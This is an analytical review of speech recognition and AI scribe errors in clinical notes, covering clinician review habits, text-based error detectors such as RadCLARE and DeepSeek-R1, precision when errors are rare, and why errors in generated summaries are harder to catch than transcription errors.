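*A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* covers the trial's 2,354 reports and, for endocrinology, lists a shorter total time for recording and transcription with speech recognition (23.7 minutes) than without it (25.4 minutes). Mohr and colleagues measured secretaries' time per minute of dictation, while the review's totals include the physician's recording time and don't adjust for the length of the dictation. Both results could still be correct if the dictations in the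 speech recognition group were shorter.

Drafts in 2003 probably had many more errors than drafts today, and Zhou and colleagues cite reviews that found productivity gains from back-end systems. The trial still shows that finding and fixing errors in a poor draft can take longer than typing the text from scratch. Confidence marks are supposed to reduce that time, but the trial compared drafts with ordinary typing, so it can't show whether marks would have helped.

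### Blanks that physicians left unfilled

Transcriptionists leave blanks in dictated notes where they can't make out a word. Blanks are the only kind of mark in these notes for which there is good evidence of what clinicians do. In one example, a physician dictated "no foreign material was identified", and the transcriptionist wrote "no foreign ??__?? was identified".

Zhou and colleagues found such blanks in 16 of the 217 signed notes (7.4%). In three instances the missing word was clinically significant. They searched the patients' later records and found no sign that these omissions had carried over into other documents, but they warn that this could happen.

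The paper doesn't report how many blanks the physicians received, but its error counts allow a rough estimate of the share they left unfilled. It counts blanks together with a few other kinds of error, such as wrong patient or physician names. This group had 35 errors when the notes reached the physicians and 18 after the physicians signed them. If the group includes every blank, the physicians received at most 35 blanks and left at least 16 unfilled, or at least 46%.

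The errors in this group fell by about half during the physicians' review, while errors of all kinds fell by 29%. Physicians may therefore have paid more attention to blanks than to unmarked errors. But the numbers are small, and a row of question marks is easier to notice than a wrong word.

Zhou and colleagues take the unfilled blanks as evidence that some clinicians don't review their notes thoroughly, if at all. That is the most natural explanation for at least some of the blanks, but some physicians may have seen the blank and forgotten the word, and others may have decided that the word didn't matter. Most of the unfilled blanks were not clinically significant, and a reader can understand "no foreign ??__?? was identified" well enough without the missing word.

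A blank in a draft is easy to see and always means that something is missing, but clinicians may still leave it unfilled. Confidence marks are less conspicuous and much less accurate, since about half of the words that current recognizers would mark are correct. A clinician who ignores blanks is unlikely to check underlined words with more care.

Still, the study used blanks rather than confidence marks. To fill a blank, the physician has to recall a missing word, while checking a confidence mark only requires judging whether the word on the page is right, which is usually easier. The study also had no group of physicians who reviewed the same notes without blanks, so it can't show how much difference the blanks made.

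Ignoring a confidence mark could also do more harm than ignoring a blank. The next reader can see that a blank stands for a missing word and ask about it. But if a clinician ignores a mark on "Lasix" and signs the note, later readers will see an ordinary drug name unless the record system keeps the mark.

A hospital could set its software to block signing while a note still has blanks. This would be reasonable because there are few blanks and each one is a real gap. The same rule would work badly for confidence marks. In the earlier example of a 500-word draft, a clinician would have to confirm or correct 34 marked words, 18 of which were already right, and would probably soon start confirming them without looking.

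### Delays before signing

Clinicians' main advantage as correctors is that they remember the patient, but that memory fades. In Zhou's study, physicians typically signed about a day after the edited text came back, but the average delay was more than four and a half days because a few notes went unsigned for weeks or months. The longest delay was 146 days, by which time a physician would probably have forgotten most of what the note should say.

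At the other extreme, at least one physician signed in less than a minute. That physician may still have reviewed the note, since the shortest dictation had only 59 words. Basma's team suggested that a short delay can help, but Zhou and colleagues don't report whether notes that waited longer had more errors, so it is unclear whether delay helps or harms.

In Zhou's study, transcriptionists removed most of the clinically significant errors and returned every note within 39 hours, most of them far sooner. These results don't support a view included in AuntMinnieEurope's *Voice recognition*, a collection of experts' opinions, that it makes little sense to wait up to two days for a proofreader who is unlikely to catch many drastic mistakes. But turnaround depends on the contract with the transcription company, as Zhou and colleagues note, so a department with a slow service might have good reason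 to complain about the delay.

### "Dictated but not read"

Some clinicians add disclaimers such as "dictated but not read" to their notes. These are honest warnings, but the reader then has to find any errors without the recording or a memory of the dictation.

Roop gives an example of how hard that job can be. A physician dictated that a patient had a severe allergy to penicillin and morphine, but the software's version called for the patient to start penicillin urgently and receive some morphine. The wording was clumsy enough to make a careful reader suspicious, but nothing in it suggested an allergy. A disclaimer would warn the reader that the sentence might be wrong, but it wouldn't help them work out what the physician had said.

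A disclaimer has the same effect as setting the confidence threshold so high that the screen marks every word. It covers all the errors, including deletions, but doesn't show where they are. Several of Kuhn's participants began to ignore marks that covered far fewer words, and readers who see the same disclaimer on every note have even less reason to act on it.

### Proofreading and feedback

Hospitals can also have somebody else check the text, either before the clinician signs or afterwards.

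When UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, introduced speech recognition in radiology, a server turned each dictation into a draft, a transcriptionist proofread it, and the radiologist then edited and signed it, according to AuntMinnie's *Transcriptionist proofreaders ease transition to speech recognition*. The transcriptionists made the larger corrections so that the radiologists could concentrate on their other work. The evidence for checking before signature is fairly strong, because transcriptionists removed many errors in Zhou's study and typed reports had a much lower rate of serious errors in Cape Town and Toronto.

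There is less evidence for auditing signed notes and telling clinicians about their errors. *Physician experience with speech recognition software in psychiatry* cites earlier work suggesting that such feedback may reduce errors over time. Errors fell slightly during the Mayo Clinic's audits, which is consistent with this, but there was no unaudited comparison group, so better software or more practice could also explain the fall.

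Audits of a small sample also give each clinician very little feedback. With the 1% sample that the Joint Commission suggests, a clinician who signs 2,000 notes a year would have 20 checked. If 7.8% of those had a clinically significant error, as in Zhou's signed notes, the clinician would hear about one or two such notes a year. The sample is enough to estimate a hospital's overall error rate, but probably too small to change how carefully each clinician reads.

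Proofreaders would probably find more errors per hour if a hospital sent them the unsigned notes with the lowest average confidence scores, though nobody appears to have tested this on clinical notes. The hospital would still need to check a random sample to measure its error rate, because notes with high average scores can contain errors too.

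## Error detectors that check the text instead of the sound

Some software looks for dictation errors in the finished text, without using the recording or the recognizer's confidence scores. These text detectors can find errors that confidence marks can't, including some missing words. They do well in tests where about half of the sentences or reports contain errors. Errors are much rarer in signed reports, and in the two tests on real English-language reports described below, more than four in five flags were false alarms. A hospital in Wuhan reported an 80% fall in its error rate after introducing a detector, but it is unclear how it counted the errors.

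### What each method can catch

A confidence score measures a recognizer's doubt about what it heard, while a text detector estimates whether the words make sense in the report.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, give an example of an error suited to a text detector. A chest X-ray report placed the tip of a catheter 3 cm below the point where the windpipe divides, and called this the lower third of the "IVC", or inferior vena cava, which carries blood up from the lower body. A catheter tip at that height would normally be in the superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart. If the radiologist misspoke and said "IVC", the recognizer transcribed the word correctly and could have given it a high confidence score, so the error shows only in the rest of the sentence.

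A text detector can miss an error that a confidence score catches when two words sound alike and both make sense. Suppose a radiologist says "hypodense lesion" and the recognizer prints "hyperdense lesion". The word may get a low confidence score because the recognizer scored the two words almost equally. But both kinds of lesion are common, so a text detector would not flag it unless another sentence contradicted it.

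Both methods can miss a dropped "no", because "The patient has chest pain" is a normal sentence.

### From word counts to language models

Early text detectors relied on word statistics. *Improving the Utility of Speech Recognition Through Error Detection* (Voll, Atkins and Forster, 2007) describes a detector for radiology reports that used co-occurrence, meaning how often words appear together. A word that rarely appears near its neighbours in other reports is more likely to be a mistake. The paper reports a detection rate as high as 96% "in some cases". That rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms, because a detector that flagged every word would find all the errors.

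Zhou's federal grant project used language models that estimate how likely each word is given the three words before it. The team trained them on 137,247 office notes and had them flag whole sentences, partly because a clinician needs the context to judge whether something is wrong. By sentence, the best model had 93% recall and 72% precision. A neural network had the same recall but 66% precision.

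The project also tried topic models, which ignore word order and estimate whether a word fits the subject of the whole note. They were meant to catch errors detectable only from the rest of the note, such as "Lasix" for "lithium". The best topic model had a precision of 26% and a recall of 23%. Nearly half of the sentences used to test the other models had errors, so if the team tested the topic model on the same sentences, flagging sentences at random would have been more precise.

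### Precision when errors are rare

The grant project's test set had 598 sentences, of which 293 (49%) contained errors. The best model had 93% recall and 72% precision, so it must have flagged about 272 of the faulty sentences and about 106 of the 305 correct ones, a false alarm rate of about 35%.

Precision at any other error rate follows from the same two figures:

precision = (recall × e) / (recall × e + false alarm rate × (1 − e))

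Here e is the share of sentences that contain errors. For every 1,000 sentences, the results would be:

| Sentences with errors | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (the test set) | 456 | 177 | 72% |
| 5% | 47 | 330 | 12% |
| 2% | 19 | 341 | 5% |

At an error rate of 5%, the model would flag more than a third of the text, and seven out of eight flags would be wrong.

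Five percent is a reasonable estimate of the share of sentences in signed notes that contain an error. Signed notes in the study by Zhou and colleagues had 0.3 errors per 100 words. The test sentences averaged about 17 words and punctuation marks, so at that rate about one sentence in 20 would contain an error.

In unedited drafts, however, Zhou and colleagues found 7.4 errors per 100 words, so half of the sentences could quite plausibly contain errors. The same detector could therefore be fairly precise for a transcriptionist working on a first draft and nearly useless for a final check. But it would save the transcriptionist little reading, because it would flag almost two-thirds of the sentences.

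The calculation assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same as errors become rarer. This is probably optimistic for signed notes, because the errors that human reviewers miss tend to be the ones that read well.

### A test on signed radiology reports

Chaudhari, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Application of a Domain-specific BERT for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, measured their error detector's precision on text that radiologists had already signed. The detector used BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. They trained it on the concluding sections of 114,008 radiology reports, to which a program had added artificial errors.

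The program changed 7.4% of the words, the error rate in the drafts that Zhou and colleagues examined. Of the errors it introduced, 34.7% were insertions and 27% were deletions. In the drafts, however, 34.7% of the errors were deletions, so the program's two figures may have been swapped. If so, the model was trained on fewer missing words than intended.

Unlike a confidence score, this detector could flag a missing word by marking the word after the suspected gap. That matters because 19 of the 34 faulty sentences in the signed reports had deletions. At the word level, the detector caught 75% of the deletions in those reports, though only 16 words were involved.

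The table compares the detector's results for whole sentences on three kinds of text:

| Text | Sentences with errors | Faulty sentences found | Correct sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors | 56% | 89% | 8% | 94% |
| Signed reports | 1.9% (34 of 1,762) | 82% (28) | 12% (207) | 12% |
| Errors collected during dictation | 100% (92) | 75% (69) | Not measured | Not measured |

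Recall was only slightly lower on the signed reports than on the artificial errors, but precision fell from 94% to 12% (the paper gives 13%), mostly because errors are rare in the signed reports. Even 12% may be an overestimate, because the team chose the threshold that worked best on those same reports.

The paper's summary gives a specificity of 99% for signed reports, meaning that the detector did not flag 99% of the correct words. Because a sentence has many words, any of which could be wrongly flagged, the share of correct sentences left unflagged was lower, at 88%. The sentence figure is more useful for someone who has to reread each flagged sentence.

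Some false alarms came from harmless differences in style. The detector flagged "Soft tissues unremarkable", probably because most of the training reports had "are" before "unremarkable". It also missed a real error, "an moderate" in place of "and moderate". Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that this mistake was common in the training reports, which nobody had screened for errors, so the model learned to treat it as normal.

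For the third test, four radiologists saved sentences in which they noticed a recognition error while dictating. Ten of the 92 sentences made grammatical and medical sense, so nobody could have identified the error without the images or the rest of the report. A detector that checks one sentence at a time is unlikely to catch such errors, which include swapping left and right or dropping a "no". The test also doesn't measure how well a detector finds errors that the radiologists overlooked.

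A separate model suggested corrections, and its first suggestion was correct for 45.6% of the errors. The correct word was among its top three suggestions for 55.9%. In many cases, a radiologist would still have to remember or work out the correct word.

### Large language models and artificial errors

General-purpose large language models can check a whole report without special training, so they can compare its sections. In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues tested five of them on speech recognition errors in radiology reports. According to *RadCLARE*, the paper on the Wuhan detector, GPT-4 found all of the clinically significant errors with a precision of 76.9%.

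Many later tests used reports with unusually high error rates. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) put 397 errors into 100 reports and left 20 others unchanged. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors. Llama 3-70b, the best tested model that a hospital could run on its own computers, found 79%. HealthDay's *Fine Tuned Large Language Models Enhance Error ID in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a study by Sun and colleagues in which exactly half of the reports in each data set had errors.

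Salam's models produced only one false alarm in 80 checks of the unchanged reports (20 reports, four models), but 20 reports are too few to establish how often false alarms would occur in routine use. The team also did not count suggestions for improvement, such as measuring a hernia from another angle, as false alarms. A radiologist would still have to read these suggestions, even if they were labelled optional.

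### Large language models and real reports

GPT-4's precision was much lower on ordinary reports. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with 10,000 real reports in which only about 6% of GPT-4's flags were correct, or roughly 15 false alarms for each real error it caught.

Kim and colleagues tried to improve on this with 1,000 real reports from a public database of intensive care records, to which they added no errors. They compared a single prompt with a process of three steps:

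1. A small, cheap model extracts the findings and the conclusion, and drops dates, headings and other details that often cause false alarms.
2. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, looks for statements that contradict each other.
3. The same model checks each suspected error again and rejects any that a trained radiologist might reasonably accept.

The single prompt flagged 191 reports, of which 12 (6.3%) had real errors, while the three steps flagged 88, of which 14 (15.9%) did. The third step removed false alarms, such as one that treated a liver report as contradictory because it described both a normal overall shape and numerous lesions.

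Assuming a $3 fee for a person to review each flagged report, the total cost per 1,000 reports fell from $586 with the single prompt to $270 with the three steps, or from about $49 to $19 per real error. That could be good value for a hospital's quality team. But five false alarms for every real error are still a lot for a busy radiologist, and Kim and colleagues consider the number of alerts excessive.

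The precision figures are probably too low, because the reviewers counted as false alarms both typographical errors and suspected errors they couldn't confirm without the images. But nobody checked the reports that the software didn't flag, so the share of errors it found is unknown. Its instructions also limited it to contradictions within the report, so it probably would have missed a wrong word that contradicts nothing else, like "hyperdense" in the earlier example.

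Checking the whole report can help catch mistakes that aren't apparent from a single sentence. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of radiology software, lists a test by Kathait and colleagues on left-right errors in 898 reports. A generative model using text alone was 97.4% accurate, compared with 36% for a commercial tool. The review lists the commercial tool's false positives as 64%, which together with its accuracy adds up to exactly 100%. This suggests that the test may have included only reports the tool had flagged, which would make the comparison unfair to the tool.

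### RadCLARE's before-and-after comparison

RadCLARE is the only detector here with results from large-scale routine use. Wuhan Union Hospital connected it to its reporting system in mid-2023. After a radiologist submits a report, the software checks it within seconds. If it finds a likely error, a pop-up shows the error in colour and a suggested correction.

In the year before, 4.19% of 571,264 finalized reports had errors, compared with 0.85% of 873,030 in the following 16 months. This 80% fall is far larger than any effect of confidence marks in the experiments. Error rates fell for X-ray, CT and MRI reports, during the day and at night, and for both attending and senior radiologists.

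The study had no control group of radiologists working without the software over the same period, so changes in staff, report templates or other checks could account for some of the fall. The Wuhan team says it plans randomized trials.

The way the hospital counted errors is a bigger problem. The team doesn't explain its method but says it lacked the resources to review every report by hand, so RadCLARE probably did at least some of the counting. If it did, the comparison is partly circular, because radiologists corrected errors the software had flagged and the same software then found fewer of them. Errors it couldn't detect would be missing from both counts.

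The team's test on 1,000 reports, in which RadCLARE found 437 of 506 errors (86.4%), can be used to estimate the possible size of this effect. If RadCLARE was the only tool used to count errors, and the errors it missed stayed as common as before, the true fall in errors would be about 69% instead of 80%, which is still a large improvement. The estimate would be lower if RadCLARE misses more errors in routine use than it did in the test.

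Either somebody removed RadCLARE's false alarms from the counts, or it produced far fewer of them in routine use than in the test. In the test, it wrongly flagged 58 of the 494 reports that the paper treats as correct, or about 12%. At that rate, false alarms alone would have put both the 4.19% and the 0.85% above 11%.

The team also describes a "hot-fix" mechanism that lets the software learn from feedback to avoid repeating its mistakes. If this changed the detector after it was introduced, and the detector was used to count errors, some of the fall could reflect fewer false alarms instead of better reports.

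### Why 1,000 reports had 506 errors

The test sample is also hard to reconcile with the hospital's own error rate. The paper says the team chose the 1,000 reports at random from the year before RadCLARE. At a rate of 4.19%, about 42 of them should have had errors. The counts by type show how large the gap is:

| Type of error | Found in the 1,000 reports | Expected from the hospital's rate that year |
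|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 310 | 41 |
| Wrong side | 35 | 0.6 |
| Wrong unit of measurement | 40 | 0.2 |
| Wrong gender | 24 | 0.4 |
| Wrong age | 18 | 0.4 |
| Wrong type of scan | 45 | 1.8 |
| Other | 34 | 1.9 |

Stricter human readers could explain some of the extra spelling errors. They explain the wrong units less convincingly, because whether a unit is wrong doesn't depend on how strict the reader is, and wrong units were about 200 times as common as expected. RadCLARE also detected 34 of the 40 wrong units, so if it produced the full-year count, that count should have been much higher. The sample was most likely designed to contain a high proportion of faulty reports, even though the paper calls the selection random.

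If so, the reported precision of 88.3% would not apply to routine use. With the test's recall and false alarm rate, and errors in 4.19% of reports, precision would be about 24%, so about three out of four pop-ups would be false alarms. Yet 44 of the 46 radiologists said they were satisfied. The false alarm rate may have been lower in practice, or the radiologists may not have minded a quick extra check. They may also have been generous to a system their own hospital had developed.

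It is also unclear how much RadCLARE's results apply to dictation, because the paper doesn't say whether the radiologists dictated or typed, and the errors don't show which they did. In one of the paper's examples, the Chinese for "upper lobe" becomes "business", which has nearly the same pronunciation. A speech recognizer could make that mistake, but so could someone typing Chinese by sound and choosing the wrong characters from a list.

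RadCLARE probably reduced errors, since a radiologist can easily fix an obvious mistake when an alert flags it and suggests a correction. But the size of the reduction is uncertain.

RadCLARE's alerts may have an advantage over confidence marks because they appear only after the radiologist has submitted the report, so they can't draw attention away from unmarked errors during the first reading. Radiologists might still proofread less carefully if they expect the software to catch their mistakes, and the Wuhan team did not test for this.

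### Real errors in Chinese reports

The main test in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 1,363 reports containing 1,551 real errors rather than artificial ones. Radiologists had made the errors in routine work, and the hospital's records showed that someone had later modified them. The team is based in Wenzhou and is separate from the group behind the US dictation studies.

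Eight language models checked 1,263 of these reports, which contained 1,431 errors. DeepSeek-R1 did best, finding 89% of all errors. It also found 89% of the omissions, which were the most common type of error, with 552 cases.

The team then compared the two best models with people on 100 faulty and 100 correct reports:

| Reader | Errors found | Correct reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
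| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Doctors from other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| People without medical training | 38% | 17% |

DeepSeek-R1 found about as many errors as the radiologists did, and a senior radiologist judged 95% of its corrections to be right. But it found only 10 of the 19 added words or phrases, while the best radiologists found 17.

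These results probably favour the models, for two reasons. The team used DeepSeek-R1 to help find errors for the answer key, though a senior radiologist made the final decisions. The team also excluded reports if checking the error required another look at the images. A detector would be most useful for catching mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, but the test contains few of these because every error came from a modified report.

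The low false alarm rate is the most important improvement over earlier detectors. If 4% of reports had errors and DeepSeek-R1 performed as it did here, a little over half of its flags would be correct. This estimate assumes that the share of faulty reports it flags equals the share of errors it finds. It also relies on only three false alarms in 100 reports, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 8.5%, in which case fewer than a third of the flags would be correct.

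DeepSeek-R1 took about 49 seconds per report, compared with 8 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team therefore suggests using DeepSeek-R1 for later quality checks instead of live assistance. All eight models were old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

### What clinicians did with the flags

None of these studies measured how often clinicians accepted, rejected or ignored a detector's flags while working on their own reports. The Wuhan team surveyed its radiologists but published no record of their responses to individual alerts. Several radiologists told the team that the alerts had made them more careful, so part of the improvement may have come from better habits, which would not show up in a count of accepted corrections.

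Kim and colleagues had physicians and radiologists judge every flag, but these reviewers had agreed to do so for research. A radiologist in the middle of a shift could dismiss an alert without reading it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues propose a system in which radiologists accept, change or reject each suggestion before signing, but they tested only how well the models found and corrected errors.

Yi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about radiology software in general, for which nearly all the evidence comes from single hospitals, past records and selected data. A hospital that already uses a detector could fill part of this gap with few extra resources. It could hide the alerts for a random half of its reports, log how users respond to the alerts in the other half, and have reviewers who don't know which reports showed alerts check a sample from both. The reviewers would also need the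 recordings, because without them they would miss the same plausible errors as the software.

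## How errors in generated summaries differ from errors in transcripts

Results from dictation are a poor guide to how well clinicians will catch errors in generated summaries. A transcriptionist can check a doubtful word against one short recording, but finding a false statement in a summary may require searching years of records. If the summary omits a fact, there is no text to check. Ambient scribes fall in between, because they work from a recording but rewrite what was said.

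The comparison is already in use. *For the record*, the 2026 review of ambient scribes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in dictated notes as evidence of what human review can do. Applying that result, or the experiments on confidence marks, to generated summaries depends on four premises:

1. The person checking the text can consult a source that settles what is correct.
2. The software is least certain where it is wrong.
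3. The errors are in words that appear on the screen.
4. The person has time to check and acts on the marks.

None of these premises fully holds even for dictation. Clinicians often lack the recording, ordinary confidence scores miss about half of the wrong words, about a third of the errors in drafts are missing words, and some physicians sign notes that still have blanks. Most of the premises are weaker still when a language model writes the text.

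### What the checker can consult

A dictated note comes from a single recording, typically about five minutes long, in which the clinician who signs the note is the only speaker.

An ambient scribe also has a recording, but a visit note often includes things that nobody said aloud. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 encounters documented with a commercial scribe from Abridge, where most of them work or were interns. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support. The clinician may have known a recent test result or observed something without mentioning it. Such edits can be correct, but nobody could confirm them from the recording.

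Mistakes can also be in the recording itself. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors, ten when interpreting the patient and ten when interpreting the clinician. One scribe repeated 11 errors in its notes, eight from the patient's speech and three from the clinician's. The other repeated 12, ten from the patient's speech and two from the clinician's. The scribes may have repeated fewer errors from the clinician's speech because they could use the clinician's original words.

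A summary of a patient's record is the hardest to check, because the record may contain hundreds of documents by many authors and the reader may never have met the patient. The record itself can also be misleading. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted unconfirmed diagnoses into notes and had language models summarize the notes. The models carried some of these diagnoses into their summaries, almost always as possibilities and in at most 0.6% of cases as confirmed. Overall quality scores barely changed. A reader who compared such a summary with the record would find the inserted diagnosis in both.

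### Uncertainty about sounds and about wording

A transcript has only one correct wording, the words the clinician said. If the recognizer splits its probability between "lithium" and "Lasix", at least one of them is wrong, so a low score indicates a possible error.

A summary can state the same fact in many ways. Suppose a record documents high blood pressure, and the model is completing the sentence "The patient has a history of". It might give "hypertension" a probability of 0.50, "high blood pressure" 0.35 and the abbreviation "HTN" 0.10 (these numbers are invented). Whichever phrase it prints gets a score of 0.50 or less, although the model is nearly certain of the fact:

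probability of the fact = sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that state it

Here the sum is 0.95. A screen that marked every phrase below 0.70 would mark "hypertension" only because there were several good ways to word it.

The opposite error, a high probability on a false statement, is more dangerous. Suppose the record lists metformin, which this patient takes for polycystic ovary syndrome, although the drug usually treats type 2 diabetes. The model could write "type 2 diabetes" with a probability of 0.90 because the drug and the disease often appear together in medical text. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, lists "overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns" among scribes' failures. Recognizers have a milder form of this problem because the sound limits what they can print.

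### How a doubtful word becomes a confident sentence

An ambient scribe's language model works mainly from the recognizer's transcript, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) explains. If that transcript contains only text, the recognizer's confidence scores are lost before the model starts writing. With invented scores, the process could go like this:

1. The clinician mentions "lithium", but the recording is muffled. The recognizer gives "Lasix" a score of 0.52 and "lithium" 0.45, so it prints "Lasix".
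2. The language model receives the word "Lasix" without the score.
3. The model writes "She takes Lasix daily". Because "Lasix" is in the transcript, the model gives the word a probability of 0.98.
4. The clinician sees an ordinary sentence. A screen that displayed the language model's own confidence would show 0.98.

If the model copies the drug name, the chance that the note has the right drug is about 51% (0.52 × 0.98).

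A language model can use context to repair a transcript. It might restore a misrecognized "lithium", for example, because the patient has bipolar disorder. The best system in O'Kane's test of surgical dictation used a language model. But a model can also turn obvious nonsense into a sentence that reads well. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where the heart drug "nebivolol" came out as "patient rapporteert geen lol" ("patient reports no fun"). Most readers would check a garbled drug name, but this sentence could pass for a remark about the patient's mood.

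A transcriptionist who can't make out a word leaves a blank. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found AI scribes that filled the gap instead. The researchers ran 142 recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial products and checked the 565 drafts they produced. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the draft listed a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another draft gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug.

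Small transcription errors can make a generated summary unsafe even when the word error rate barely changes. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 simulated consultations and kept the language model and its instructions the same. Mild noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of outputs rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one example, the recognizer dropped "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the note recorded a rash that the patient had denied.

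The doubling is only approximate, because another language model did the safety ratings and somewhat louder noise gave a slightly lower rate (25.7%). Noise can also replace harmless errors with serious ones without changing the word error rate much.

Jiang's team then required the model to support safety-related statements with exact quotations from the transcript, and to leave a field empty if it had none. In the loudest background noise, this reduced unsafe outputs from 40.4% to 33.5%. A quotation shows only that the words are in the transcript, so a wrongly transcribed drug name would still pass. A scribe could preserve the recognizer's uncertainty by giving each statement the lowest confidence score among its quoted words, but the team did not test this.

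### A missing "as needed" and a missing allergy

The oxycodone order that Zhou and colleagues found was missing "PRN" ("as needed") at a specific point, after "every four hours", and anyone who replayed that part of the recording could have restored it.

A scribe's draft might record a prescription but no allergy status, even though the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. Every sentence in such a note can be true, but a later reader can't tell whether the patient has no allergies, nobody asked, or the scribe left the answer out. Because a language model is supposed to leave out most of what it reads, an omission doesn't create a gap in any particular sentence. *For the record* points out that transcription has to be faithful to what was spoken, while writing a note requires judgement about what can safely be left out. Two reviewers can therefore disagree about whether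 something is an omission.

Transcripts can also omit allergies. One dictated draft in Zhou's study reduced a list of four allergies to "yellow dye", an error that anyone with the recording could have corrected in seconds.

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, explains that clinicians have trouble catching omissions because they have to remember what is missing, whereas they only have to recognize a wrong statement when they read it. Remembering is harder if they review their notes after seeing several other patients.

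Omissions made up 69% of the errors in that study (88 of 127), or 83% for one scribe and 54% for the other. Marks can only cover visible text, so they could have covered at most 17% of the first scribe's errors and 46% of the second's. In the 2008 experiment with newspaper sentences, marks helped overall only if they covered more than half of all errors. That threshold may not apply to clinical notes, but if it does, even perfect marks would not have helped overall for either scribe.

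Omissions were a minority of errors in some studies. They made up 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, and 10 of the 46 errors in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories. One of the other errors in that test changed a prawn allergy to "nil known". That error was at least visible, but a hurried reader could easily accept such a routine phrase.

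### An inserted "no" and an unsupported diagnosis

The recognizer added "no" to a report of a bile duct obstruction, which reversed the finding. A mark on that word would have shown the reader exactly what to check, and deleting the word would have corrected the sentence.

An unsupported diagnosis in a generated summary has no misrecognized word to highlight. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report one draft that wrongly said a patient had diabetes and another that included a history of osteoporosis without evidence. Each word in "The patient has diabetes" is ordinary, and the error is in the whole claim. The patient's own doctor might notice it at once, but someone who doesn't know the patient would have to search the record for diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and might still not be sure the diagnosis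 was wrong.

Some false statements come from words that the recognizer transcribed correctly. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues describe, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. Scribes also wrote up telephone consultations as if the clinician had physically examined the patient. In one, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the draft still had an examination section describing the rash.

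A scribe can also attach a correct statement to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that a scribe can record a clinician's question as a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. User comments in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) describe scribes similarly confusing patients' histories with those of their caregivers. All of these errors could occur even when recognition scores are high.

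### Errors in ambient drafts

The three main studies here all checked drafts before clinicians had corrected them:

| Study | Drafts | With any error | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro: simulated visits, two scribes | 44 | 70% | 69% of errors |
| Taylor and colleagues: real visits, rated by the treating physician | 356 | 32% | In 18% of drafts |
| Fox and colleagues: recorded and scripted consultations, three scribes | 565 | 31% | In 15% of drafts |

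The last two studies agree closely, but this may be a coincidence. Fox and colleagues used AI models to propose errors and AI reviewers to try to refute them. The reviewers accepted 9.3% of the proposed errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones, with nothing else changed. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled drafts had an error.

Human checks suggest that false alarms did not inflate the published 31% rate. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors and another upheld all 12 they saw. But the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected errors mixed in with these to be real, so either the strict standard missed real errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a study asks them to check. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, which probably led to more invented names and dates than in normal use. Without those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%.

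Most of the errors in Taylor's study were minor, but 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Physicians gave this rating to 9 of the 41 invented statements and 7 of the 64 omissions. Omissions were more common but less often serious, though the numbers are small. Because the physicians judged drafts of their own visits, they may have missed omissions of details they had forgotten.

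Few generated sentences contain invented statements. In a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them. Most highlights on generated text would therefore probably fall on correct sentences, as they would in an accurate transcript.

Clinicians' own notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which 31% of ambient notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits contained invented content. They also cite a test in which raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes below human notes on every measure. According to TechTarget, the scribes were less consistent than clinicians with background noise, face masks or non-native English speakers. By contrast, in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 ambient notes scored higher than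 the clinicians' notes for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

### Notes that clinicians edited and signed

No published study appears to have counted the errors left in signed ambient notes, as Zhou and colleagues did for dictated ones. Researchers have instead compared drafts with final notes, which shows the changes clinicians made but not the errors they missed.

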